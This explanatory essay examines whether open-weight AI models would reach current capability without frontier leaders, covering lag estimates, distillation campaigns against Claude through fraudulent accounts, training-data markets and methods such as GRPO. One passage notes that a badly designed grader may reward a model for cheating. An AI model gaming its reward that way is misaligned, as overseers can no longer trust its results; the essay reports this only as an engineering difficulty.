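# Would open-weight AI models reach current capability levels without frontier leaders pushing ahead?

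## The question and the terms it needs

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Open developers that release strong ones include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba in China and Ai2 in the United States. The most capable models at any given time have come from a few frontier leaders, today mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to their best models but keep the parameters private. Open-weight models have lagged these models by months. Researchers disagree about how much of the open developers' progress comes from their own computing power, research and data, and how much depends on the leaders' advances.

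The answer bears on a common strategy, which is to keep closed models well ahead of open and foreign ones. Anthropic, for example, has argued that democracies have a limited window in which to lock in a large lead over China by 2028. The ratchet objection to this strategy is that a lead wears off unless the leader keeps renewing it. Open developers catch up within months, so staying ahead means advancing again, and each advance raises the level of capability that open models later inherit, at which point nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. The objection takes for granted that open developers would not have reached the same level anyway. If they would have, and just as soon, a leader that holds back gives up its lead and makes open models no less capable. If they would have got there two years later, holding back buys two years. (Anthropic's own proposals, such as tighter controls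 on chips, mostly slow the followers, so the objection touches them only so far as the leaders also speed up.)

### The counterfactual

The question compares the capability of the best open-weight model on some date with what it would have been if the leaders had stopped advancing earlier and everything that depended on their advances had changed accordingly. Open developers might still have reached the same level on the same date, reached it later, or stalled below it. We therefore need to estimate both how far short open models would fall on a given date and how much longer they would take to reach a given level. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, claims that by exploiting the answers of US models, Chinese developers make "faster and larger capability gains than they would independently" (CNAS 2026).

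Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives each model a single capability score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's o1-mini stood at the frontier in September 2024 with about 137 points, and by April 2026 Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 had about 152. A concrete version of the question is how many of those 15 points open developers would have gained if the leaders had stopped two years ago. The exact stopping date matters because the o1 models, released that September, were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Stopping in August 2024 rather than October would have removed the public demonstration that this works.

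For the future, the question is what would happen if the leaders slowed down now. The starting conditions are different because open developers already know how to train reasoning models, have whatever text they collected from the leaders' systems, and can use today's models, including their own, in their research. Even if the leaders have greatly affected open models since 2024, their future effect may be smaller. *America First* (2026) argues that if Chinese progress follows the public progress of US models, pacing US models alone might slow the whole world without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation and that the missing number is the share of any non-US release that depends on what US models can publicly do.

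"Slowing down" can also mean several things. One is that leaders do less research, running fewer experiments and not attempting the next level of capability. Others would then have less to copy, although researchers who leave may continue their work elsewhere, perhaps at an open developer.

The leaders might instead delay release while continuing to work internally. Outsiders could not query the new model, but the companies would still have the capability and people who know how they achieved it. *America First* observes that the public frontier could slow without progress inside the companies slowing much, and that the companies could keep their lead this way. Short delays already occur. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April.

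Or the growth of computing power might slow, through a cap on large training runs, a shortage of chips or a fall in investment. The effect depends largely on whose growth slows. A limit on the leaders alone leaves the followers' budgets intact and may even free chips for them, while a limit on the world's chip supply affects everyone. The followers already spend far less on computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at more than ten times that of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

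### How a model is made

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and code, which teaches it language, facts and much general skill. At this point it can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then shapes its reasoning, tool use and behaviour.

One form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known result or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely.

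SFT needs good answers to imitate, and a leader's model can generate them in bulk. Training a model on text that another model generated is now called distillation. (In the older, narrower sense, the student learns from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word, not just from the words it chose.) In RLVR, the model learns from its own successes and failures, which requires tasks, automatic checkers and enough computing power for many attempts. Lambert (2026), a developer of Ai2's open Olmo models, concluded in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that distillation seemed to matter less as reinforcement learning grew.

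In practice, the stages overlap somewhat. Beren Millidge thinks most commentators oversell distillation, but he argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that text from frontier models gives a model a very good start on reasoning, especially when developers mix it in before post-training. A developer can also have a stronger model judge its own model's answers, which scaling01 also counts as distillation.

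### The routes from a leader to an open model

Training on a leader's outputs, known as distillation, is the route that gets most attention. CNAS points to two indirect benefits. The leader's data centres generate the text, which frees the follower's scarce computing power for other uses. And once one Chinese developer has absorbed the gains, others can distil from its model freely.

Competitors can learn a good deal from a frontier model without getting any data from its developer. Its release shows them that something is possible, so they can work on it with less fear of wasting effort. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile and gives the example of o1, which other developers followed within months with several reasoning models of their own, some trained with several times less compute.

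Leaders also publish their research, or at least used to. Epoch AI's essay credits OpenAI and Google with modern language models built on the Transformer architecture and with scaling laws, the regularities that link a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. Leaders could learn from DeepSeek's research too, because it openly described two methods it had devised: a more efficient attention mechanism, MLA, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO.

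People carry knowledge when they change jobs, and Epoch AI mentions moves from OpenAI to Mistral AI, a French developer of open models. People also bring knowledge home after training abroad. CEPA's *Americas AI advantage depends on competition and compute* recounts that Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and interned at Google Brain and Meta before he returned to Beijing. Knowledge can also spread without anyone moving, and Lambert describes it as accepted in Silicon Valley that researchers chat with friends after work about the latest technical secrets of their models.

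Money and chips are the least direct route. When the leaders do well, investors become more willing to fund other developers of language models, and chipmakers become more willing to design chips for them. Open developers benefit from both, though they also have to compete with the leaders for chips. It is hard to tell how much of their funding results from the leaders' success. For example, Moonshot's plan to list its shares in Hong Kong, which Zvi Mowshowitz reports from Bloomberg in *On Kimi K3*, followed the success of Moonshot's own model.

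Companies can also follow frontier leaders by stealing from them. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) listed cyber intrusions and insiders among the ways Chinese companies might obtain algorithmic secrets and training data. She judged that several other factors, both legitimate and illegitimate, did at least as much as distillation to help Chinese companies follow quickly, and she warned against making policy as if their advances rested on theft alone.

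A slowdown would not close all of these routes. If leaders delay a model's release, open developers immediately lose the chance to use its outputs and don't learn what it can do unless word gets out, but people can still change jobs and share what they know. If leaders do less research, every route stays open, but there is less and less new to pass on. If computing power grows more slowly, outputs and publications could remain available while money and chips become scarce. None of these slowdowns would take away what open developers have already learned.

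### How far behind open models are

To measure the lag, one needs a scale that covers models from different years. No single benchmark will do, because old tests become too easy and new ones start out too hard. The ECI solves this with a method from educational testing. It gives each model *m* one capability, *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*, and predicts the model's score as

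score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar capability sharply. Epoch AI fits all these numbers together, choosing the values that best reproduce the available scores, so a model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 had about 126 points at its release in March 2023, GPT-5 has 150 and GPT-5.5 has about 158.

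In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI used this index to estimate the lag. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This rule is lenient because it counts the open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of the re-estimates that Epoch AI makes by resampling its benchmark data. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher, the lag is six months. The average difference in score was 8 points. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points amount to about seven months of progress, which is closer to the six-month estimate.

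The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in one domain, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it, although AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. AISI also says that readers cannot infer anything about other capabilities from these results. Barry's later estimate for Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a cyber version of the ECI and falls at the upper end of AISI's range.

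Other estimates of the lag range from three to ten months, and much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* (2026), from the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months where the test data are public but 8 to 10 months where they are private, probably because open developers tune their models more heavily to public tests. Epoch AI says its own figure may be too low for the same reason, and also because leaders do not always release their best models. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) reports that Mozilla, which advocates for open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The newest estimate, in Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), puts Moonshot's Kimi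 K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Epoch AI's often-quoted figure of 7 months is the average gap between Chinese and US models since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It does not measure the gap between open and closed models, because Chinese developers keep some of their models closed.

The sources also disagree on the trend. AISI sees the lag on cyber tasks shrinking. Epoch AI's estimate of four months is slightly longer than the three months it found for 2023 to October 2025. The WeirdML team thinks the lag has grown since DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, while Lambert called the lag steady at about six months.

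The size of the gap between open models and the frontier depends on whether one counts backward or forward. The backward-looking gap, which Epoch AI, AISI and the WeirdML team report, is how far back one has to go to find a frontier no better than the open models of the day. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, so the backward-looking gap for January 2025 is 4.3 months. The forward-looking gap is how long open models will need to match the leader's newest model, which requires a forecast.

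The two measures can differ widely after a jump at the frontier. scaling01 unofficially estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind looking backward, but that Moonshot and Z.ai would each need between eight and nine months from the launch of Mythos Preview to match that model. The forecast extends the two companies' past trends, which already include whatever the leaders contributed, so it describes a world in which the leaders carry on as before. A steady lag is also ambiguous, since it would appear whether the leaders help the followers keep pace or the followers advance equally fast on their own.

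## The case that open models advance because the leaders do

One explanation for the steady lag is that the leaders pull the followers along. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may sometimes move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) makes the strongest version of the claim, calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

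The argument rests on a difference in cost. Hindustan Times reports that US developers now spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. A leader has no stronger model to learn from, so it has to pay for all the failed attempts its model makes before producing solutions that work. A follower can collect those solutions and train on them, which is much cheaper, but only once the leader's model exists. Followers that rely on this method can therefore stay close to the leader but not overtake it.

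Some Chinese executives see it the same way. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* recounts that ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said that copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and that the company would struggle to get ahead that way. The Information reported instead that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, warned in July 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to original work.

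Followers can also depend on the leaders without collecting any of their text. SemiAnalysis divides recent progress into eras, each beginning when a closed developer makes an advance and deploys it widely. Other developers then work out how the advance was made and reproduce it. SemiAnalysis also finds that in each new era open models take half as long to catch up as in the one before, so the leaders may still set the direction of progress even as their lead gets shorter.

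### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

The most detailed accusation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the three companies broke its terms of service.

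MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot, with over 3.4 million, sought a wider range of skills, including data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer, and later tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind Claude's answers. DeepSeek, with over 150,000, sought reasoning on many kinds of task and had Claude grade answers against set criteria. It also sought answers that would pass Chinese censorship on politically sensitive questions.

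DeepSeek could use those grades as the reward in its own reinforcement learning. Anthropic says distillers may also want a leader's model to write the tens of thousands of tasks that such training needs. A follower that has moved from imitation to reinforcement learning may therefore still rely on a leader for tasks and grades.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model in the meantime, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently thought the new model's answers would be more useful than its predecessor's, which is consistent with followers needing the leaders to keep advancing. The switch doesn't show how much MiniMax gained from the new model.

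OpenAI wrote to the US House Select Committee on China on 12 February, eleven days before Anthropic's disclosure. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on capabilities that US developers had built. The News describes the technique at issue as using an established model to evaluate a newer model's answers, which is similar to the grading that Anthropic observed. Mahmood told the same committee in written testimony that Google and xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

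The letter extended an older complaint. According to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft claimed shortly after R1's launch in January 2025 that DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT. If the claim is right, R1's low reported cost of about $6 million is a poor guide to what a reasoning model would cost a developer with no leader to learn from.

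Later counts are much larger. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* records that Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, over about six weeks in spring 2026, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. According to Hindustan Times, by September Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

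### What the counts can't show

The main weakness of this evidence is that counts of exchanges measure how much a model was used, not what effect that use had. SCSP, a US think tank that wants to protect the American lead, notes that nobody has independently verified the companies' figures and that convergence between US and Chinese models "does not establish causation".

The practice is almost certainly widespread. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, so the evidence doesn't depend on US companies' claims. The documents show Chinese companies and universities using US models to produce training data, largely for smaller models. The effect is much harder to establish. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*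 argues for sanctions but concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much capability a campaign adds. It says the benefit is likely to vary with the skill in question and with how well the developer can use the data.

MiniMax had more than 80 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, but volume is a poor measure of how much each company gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains why. If a developer has no training pipeline for some skill, a little data from the best model can greatly improve its own model. Most distillation, however, is routine processing of existing text, which many other models could do. A total that combines the two doesn't show what a developer would have lacked without Claude.

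The gap between US and Chinese models also doesn't clearly follow the amount of distillation. By SCSP's approximate reading of the ECI, the gap shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November. Just Security reports that Google saw distillation attempts increase over roughly the year in which the gap was growing. The dependence view could still be right, because the leaders may have advanced faster, and the gap might have grown even more without distillation.

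Cutting off the followers' access and seeing what happens to their models would be more informative. Something like this began in autumn 2026, when Anthropic introduced defences that it says reduced the data harvested from Claude by 90% to 99%. In November, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, compared with three to six months in September.

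Several things changed at once. The US government had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai reportedly postponed releases because it was short of chips. The index that Tom's Hardware used to compare the models had recently changed its methodology, which put Chinese models slightly further back. A month later, Raschka estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model on that index, was only 93 days behind. Access may not have fallen much either. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays an anonymously sourced report that the two companies turned to OpenAI's newest model instead, though nobody has published technical evidence for it.

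### How large a delay

Anthropic claims that distillation helps Chinese developers advance, and it has become more specific about how much. In December 2025, Chhabra told a Senate subcommittee on the company's behalf that distillation helped these developers stay "right on our heels" despite their lack of computing power (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). In its disclosure two months later, Anthropic said that their rapid advances depended "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models.

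Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) attributes the small gap to two workarounds. Chinese developers obtain US chips, or rent them abroad, despite export controls. They also get access to US models, which they use for distillation and as research tools. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed both routes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July statement on open-weight models that distillation lets China build better models than its chips would ordinarily allow, because it takes much less computing power than training from scratch. He wrote that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the US frontier but can't make them equal or superior.

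These claims are about how much later the followers reach each level of capability. In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, US developers release far more capable models in 2028 and China has similar capabilities in 2029 or 2030. The delay could grow, because the leaders would use their extra computing power and their own models to find further improvements. But nothing in the scenario keeps the followers permanently below any given level.

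Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models at four months, so a lead of 12 to 24 months would mean that they arrive 8 to 20 months later than they do now. Anthropic gives a single figure for chips and model access together, so we can't tell how much of this delay would come from ending distillation.

The scenario also differs from a slowdown at the frontier, because the leaders advance at full speed while the followers lose access. And it is about China, whether or not Chinese developers release their models' weights. Anthropic thinks these developers are starting to keep their best models private. If so, a capability could reach China some time before it reaches everyone else.

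### Would slowing the leaders slow everyone?

*America First* suggests that US developers could slow the whole field by themselves. Its argument starts from an apparent contradiction in the US debate. People warn that China will take the lead if the United States slows down, but sometimes the same people say that Chinese models progress by copying American ones. If Chinese models do progress this way, *America First* argues, Chinese developers may be trying to keep up without being able to take the lead.

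The inference begins with a link between US and Chinese progress. The essay describes its evidence for this link as mostly "a few interesting tweets", including accusations by Anthropic and the White House and a rough estimate for Kimi K3 by the researcher Gavin Leech. The disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI support the link better, at least as evidence of use.

The claim that followers need the leaders' models is much weaker than the claim that they use them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares the followers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. Unlike the water-skier, who sinks when the boat stops, a cyclist who loses the rider in front carries on more slowly.

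The available estimates suggest that followers would fall further behind but keep advancing if they couldn't track the leaders so closely. ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind the US and thinks the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China couldn't follow so closely. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* cites an estimate of about 13 months based on computing power alone. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

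These figures measure the gap while the leaders keep advancing. To predict what would happen if the leaders stopped, we need to know how fast open models would improve with nothing new to copy. Suppose open models are 8 points behind on the ECI and have been gaining 14 points a year, the same as the frontier. If they could sustain half that speed on their own, they would need nearly 14 months to reach the level at which the leaders stopped. At a tenth of that speed, they would need almost six years. In both cases, they could then go beyond that level.

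Amodei draws a more cautious conclusion than *America First* from a similar premise. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he says that if US companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. This treats the lead as a fixed amount of time. If the followers partly depend on the leaders, they slow down too, and the lead lasts longer. In the example above, a lead worth seven months at full speed would last almost 14 months if the followers kept only half their speed. So Anthropic's claim that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on US models, if true, gives the US more room to slow down than Amodei's warning suggests.

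The inference also holds only if all the leaders take part. If one continues, followers can switch to learning from its models, much as DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly switched from Claude to GPT-6 Astra. Followers might also respond by spending less on copying and more on their own research. Zhang's ban on distillation suggests that ByteDance, at least, prefers this even while there is still plenty to copy.

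The effect also depends on the kind of slowdown. ChinaTalk expects that if the leaders' computing power or their use of AI in research were limited, the United States would lose much of its lead, but probably not all of it. It is more optimistic about longer delays before release. Suppose following the leaders puts Chinese developers about six months ahead of where they would otherwise be. If US companies hold each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the best models on each side, including unreleased ones, might stay the same or even grow.

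Even if we had the number that *America First* asks for, a high share wouldn't prove that followers would stall on their own. A developer that has Claude grade its model's answers might otherwise use one of its own models or pay people to do it. We need to know how much of the leaders' contribution the followers could replace, and how long that would take.

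## The case that open developers would get there on their own

Beren Millidge thinks followers could replace most of what they take from the leaders' models. In June 2026, he said Chinese progress would not stop, or slow much, without access to those models. His company, Zyphra, also trains on text from other models, so he knows the practice first-hand but may have a reason to defend it.

Millidge first points out that the leaders buy their training examples from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which hire experts in fields like mathematics, medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. He calls this distilling from humans, whereas Chinese developers distil from the leaders' models and from each other's. They prefer models because experts are slow and expensive to manage and a model's answers are nearly as good. If they had to, they could hire experts too.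 China has plenty of them, although Millidge says he doesn't know how large its industry for this work is.

Millidge also thinks that the examples matter less than people assume. Developers use them mostly in SFT and just before it. The large gains come later, from RLVR, where the model learns from its own attempts and another model's answers can even do harm. A shortage of varied tasks, checkers that a model can't cheat and good engineering holds developers back at that stage, and he says they have to build all of these themselves. A developer with no examples to start from can let its model attempt each problem many times, fine-tune it on the correct answers and repeat. This takes more computing power, but DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that a model can learn to reason without a teacher's examples.

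Evidence on where the gains come from is mixed. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, Mistral Large 4 improved mainly through reinforcement learning, whereas Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seems to have gained more from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), perhaps because Chinese developers distil more. One founder of a company that sells training tasks told Barber and Denain, in their market survey for Epoch AI's newsletter, that trailing developers tend to favour SFT because large reinforcement learning systems are hard to build. If trailing developers still get much of their improvement from imitation, losing good examples would hurt them more than Millidge expects.

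The newsletter Interconnected (not to be confused with Lambert's Interconnects) reached a similar view after its author visited most of the leading Chinese developers, including the three that Anthropic accused in February. It describes distillation as a quick fix for a lack of data. Companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax need it most because they have few other sources of data, while Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi can draw on data from their other products. Losing distillation would be "a temporary setback" for some developers and would hurt the independent ones most.

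Interconnected supported this division by noting that Anthropic had publicly accused only independent companies. Anthropic has since attributed a larger campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba, so companies with a big parent are evidently tempted too. If the independents would suffer most, open-weight models would be set back heavily, because three of the independents, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, make several of the best.

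Toner was more cautious in her Senate testimony. She explained that distillation can't copy a whole model. It can speed up or replace some steps, mainly the production of training data, but the developer still needs algorithms, chips and capable engineers. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies follow so quickly, though she said public information doesn't show how significant it is.

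Toner's argument only partly supports the independence view. The factors she considered at least as important as distillation include the skill of Chinese researchers, but also illegitimate ways of getting information from leading companies. She mentioned a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and a man whom a US court convicted in January 2026 of taking confidential information from Google, much of it about AI chips. A company that learned a leader's methods this way would still depend on the leader's research, so overall dependence could be large even if distillation were fairly unimportant.

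### What the substitute costs

To replace the leaders' models, a developer needs expert-written examples for SFT and training environments for reinforcement learning. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of Excel or a repository of code, in which a model can act. It comes with tasks and a grader that scores each attempt. Barber and Denain collected prices from interviews with 18 people in the industry and from published estimates:

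| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | about $2,400 |
| Exclusive use of a product | four to five times the non-exclusive price |

Experts are expensive, but a developer doesn't need an enormous number of them. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* reports that Mercor pays up to $200 an hour. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes a set of tests for which Mercor had 256 professionals each spend five to ten days building simulated firms. Even at the top rate for eight hours a day, their pay would have totaled only about $2 million to $4 million.

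Developers can also make some environments automatically, especially for coding. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe a public project that began with 450,000 proposed changes to software on GitHub and looked for accepted changes that fixed a described problem and came with tests. A language model worked out how to install each program. The project then ran the tests before and after the fix, and kept a task only if at least one test failed before and all the failing tests passed afterwards. This left about 21,000 tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At the usual prices, buying that many tasks would have cost between $5 million and $49 million, and the computing power to train on them would have cost about $59 million.

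The leaders spend much more than this. ARI's *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025) estimates that each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation. In September 2025 Anthropic was reportedly considering spending more than that on environments alone over the following year. But Barber and Denain note that computing power costs far more, and that OpenAI was expected to use about $19 billion worth of it for research and development in 2026. Large companies like Alibaba or ByteDance could probably afford to replace distilled data, but doing so would be a bigger burden for a company the size of Moonshot.

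### Who sells it

Chinese developers already buy this substitute, mostly from the United States. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, which summarises a Forbes investigation, names Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance as customers of US data companies. It reports that the six largest Chinese developers together spend about $500 million a year with these companies. That is an average of about $83 million each, roughly a twelfth of ARI's estimate for a leading developer. The total is quite uncertain because, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, it comes from two data-labelling entrepreneurs who relied on estimates from Tencent and ByteDance executives.

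In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 new companies selling environments, most of them with fewer than 20 employees. But Dagher cites an industry count in which four US companies hold more than 75% of the market. ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies that sell to Chinese developers. One of them, AfterQuery, reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annual revenue from China, while Mercor gets about 2% of its own.

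Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that those environments played a huge part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. If they are right, some gains that people attribute to distillation may have come from ordinary purchases.

But purchased data also builds on some of the leaders' work. Anthropic is often a new environment company's first customer and sometimes advises it on building its products. Chinese developers have reportedly bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those products work. ChinaTalk points out that even when a leader pays for exclusive use, the seller can apply what it learned to a similar product for someone else. The sellers also use frontier models, and Mercor's chief executive says the company spends more on them than on its staff.

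If the leaders stopped advancing, data sellers would keep offering their existing products but would have less reason to develop harder ones, unless other customers replaced the leaders' spending. If the leaders only delayed releasing models, the effect would be smaller, because they would still be ordering data for internal work.

The US government could also close this route. Dagher proposes extending the rules that restrict sales of Americans' personal data to China so that they cover AI training data. Sellers also face pressure from competitors. Kulikova of the Russian outlet RB.RU reports that the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI criticised Mercor for selling to Chinese clients, and that Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

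Enforcement wouldn't stop every leak. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that hackers who broke into Mercor in March 2026 allegedly offered its data for $1 million. Mercor pays its contractors more than that every day, although outsiders don't know how much useful training data the hackers took. Chinese developers can also buy data from other countries. Palazzolo reports that Appen, an Australian company and one of the oldest in the industry, increasingly serves them.

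### China's own supply

China has a large data-labelling workforce, but most of these workers don't seem to do expert tasks, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis or an engineer designing a difficult programming task. Global Times' *China's data annotation industry highlights how employment evolves with tech advancement* gives official figures of seven annotation bases and 95,000 workers at the end of 2025. Its examples of the work include preparing data that helps self-driving cars recognise obstacles. Sixth Tone describes workers in inland centres who sort and tag images, audio and text. A developer that wants expert data needs other people and other kinds of quality control.

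In *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (2026), Lambert found that Chinese developers tend to build their reinforcement learning data themselves instead of buying it. Interconnected heard from one team that had tried Chinese suppliers and found their data too poor to be worth the time and money. The two writers visited China at about the same time and may have heard from some of the same people, so their accounts may not be independent. But a co-founder of Z.ai has also complained that China's high-quality data is "fragmented and scattered".

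Sources disagree about how quickly this could change. Interconnected calls the missing industry a problem "but not a hard problem", because such businesses need little capital and would appear once developers were willing to pay. The Information also argues that the US start-ups have no lasting protection against competitors. Kourabi and Patel report that Chinese investors are already trying to set up cheaper domestic rivals. Dagher, however, argues that newcomers would struggle to match the know-how that the leading suppliers have built up over years of working with AI developers.

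Barber and Denain's interviews suggest that the difficulty is management. One founder said the hard part is supervising experts and checking their work, not finding them. Contractors may quietly use a language model instead of doing the task themselves, and a badly designed grader may reward a model for cheating. Finding such faults takes many rounds of testing. Chinese companies can learn to do this, but they can't speed it up much by hiring more experts.

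### What open developers have invented

The independence view also needs open developers to be capable of original research, and for this it has good evidence. In February 2024 DeepSeek published a reinforcement learning algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many open developers now use for RLVR. It adapts PPO, an algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017. PPO usually needs a second neural network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how good each answer is likely to be. GRPO saves the cost of this network by comparing several answers to the same question:

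1. The model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward *r*, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The algorithm calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the group. For answer *i*, this advantage is *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Training makes the words in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once.

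If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore look for tasks that a model already solves occasionally. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

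This also shows how much examples from a stronger model can help. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64. If imitating the examples first raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 99.9%. Without the examples, the model would need about 670 attempts to have the same chance, more than ten times as many. So Millidge is right that a developer can do without a stronger model, but on hard problems this may take much more computing power, which Chinese developers lack.

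Other developers adopted GRPO within about a year. In 2025, Alibaba used it to train Qwen3, and Mistral used a modified version for its first reasoning model, Magistral. Ai2 built on it for Olmo 3.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA), published in May 2024, reduces the memory a model needs while it writes. To refer back to earlier words, a language model normally stores a large set of numbers for each one. MLA compresses these numbers. DeepSeek reported that its V2 model needed 93% less of this memory than its previous large model. Moonshot used MLA in Kimi K2 the following year. The saving also matters for reinforcement learning, where generating attempts can take more than 70% of the training time. ChinaTalk notes that this step depends heavily on fast memory, which Chinese chips are short of.

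To train Kimi K2, Moonshot used Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters that the independent researcher Keller Jordan introduced in 2024, and added its own safeguard against the instabilities that can ruin a large training run. Z.ai also used Muon for GLM-4.5, and for GLM-5 it adopted a later DeepSeek method that reduces the computation needed to process long texts.

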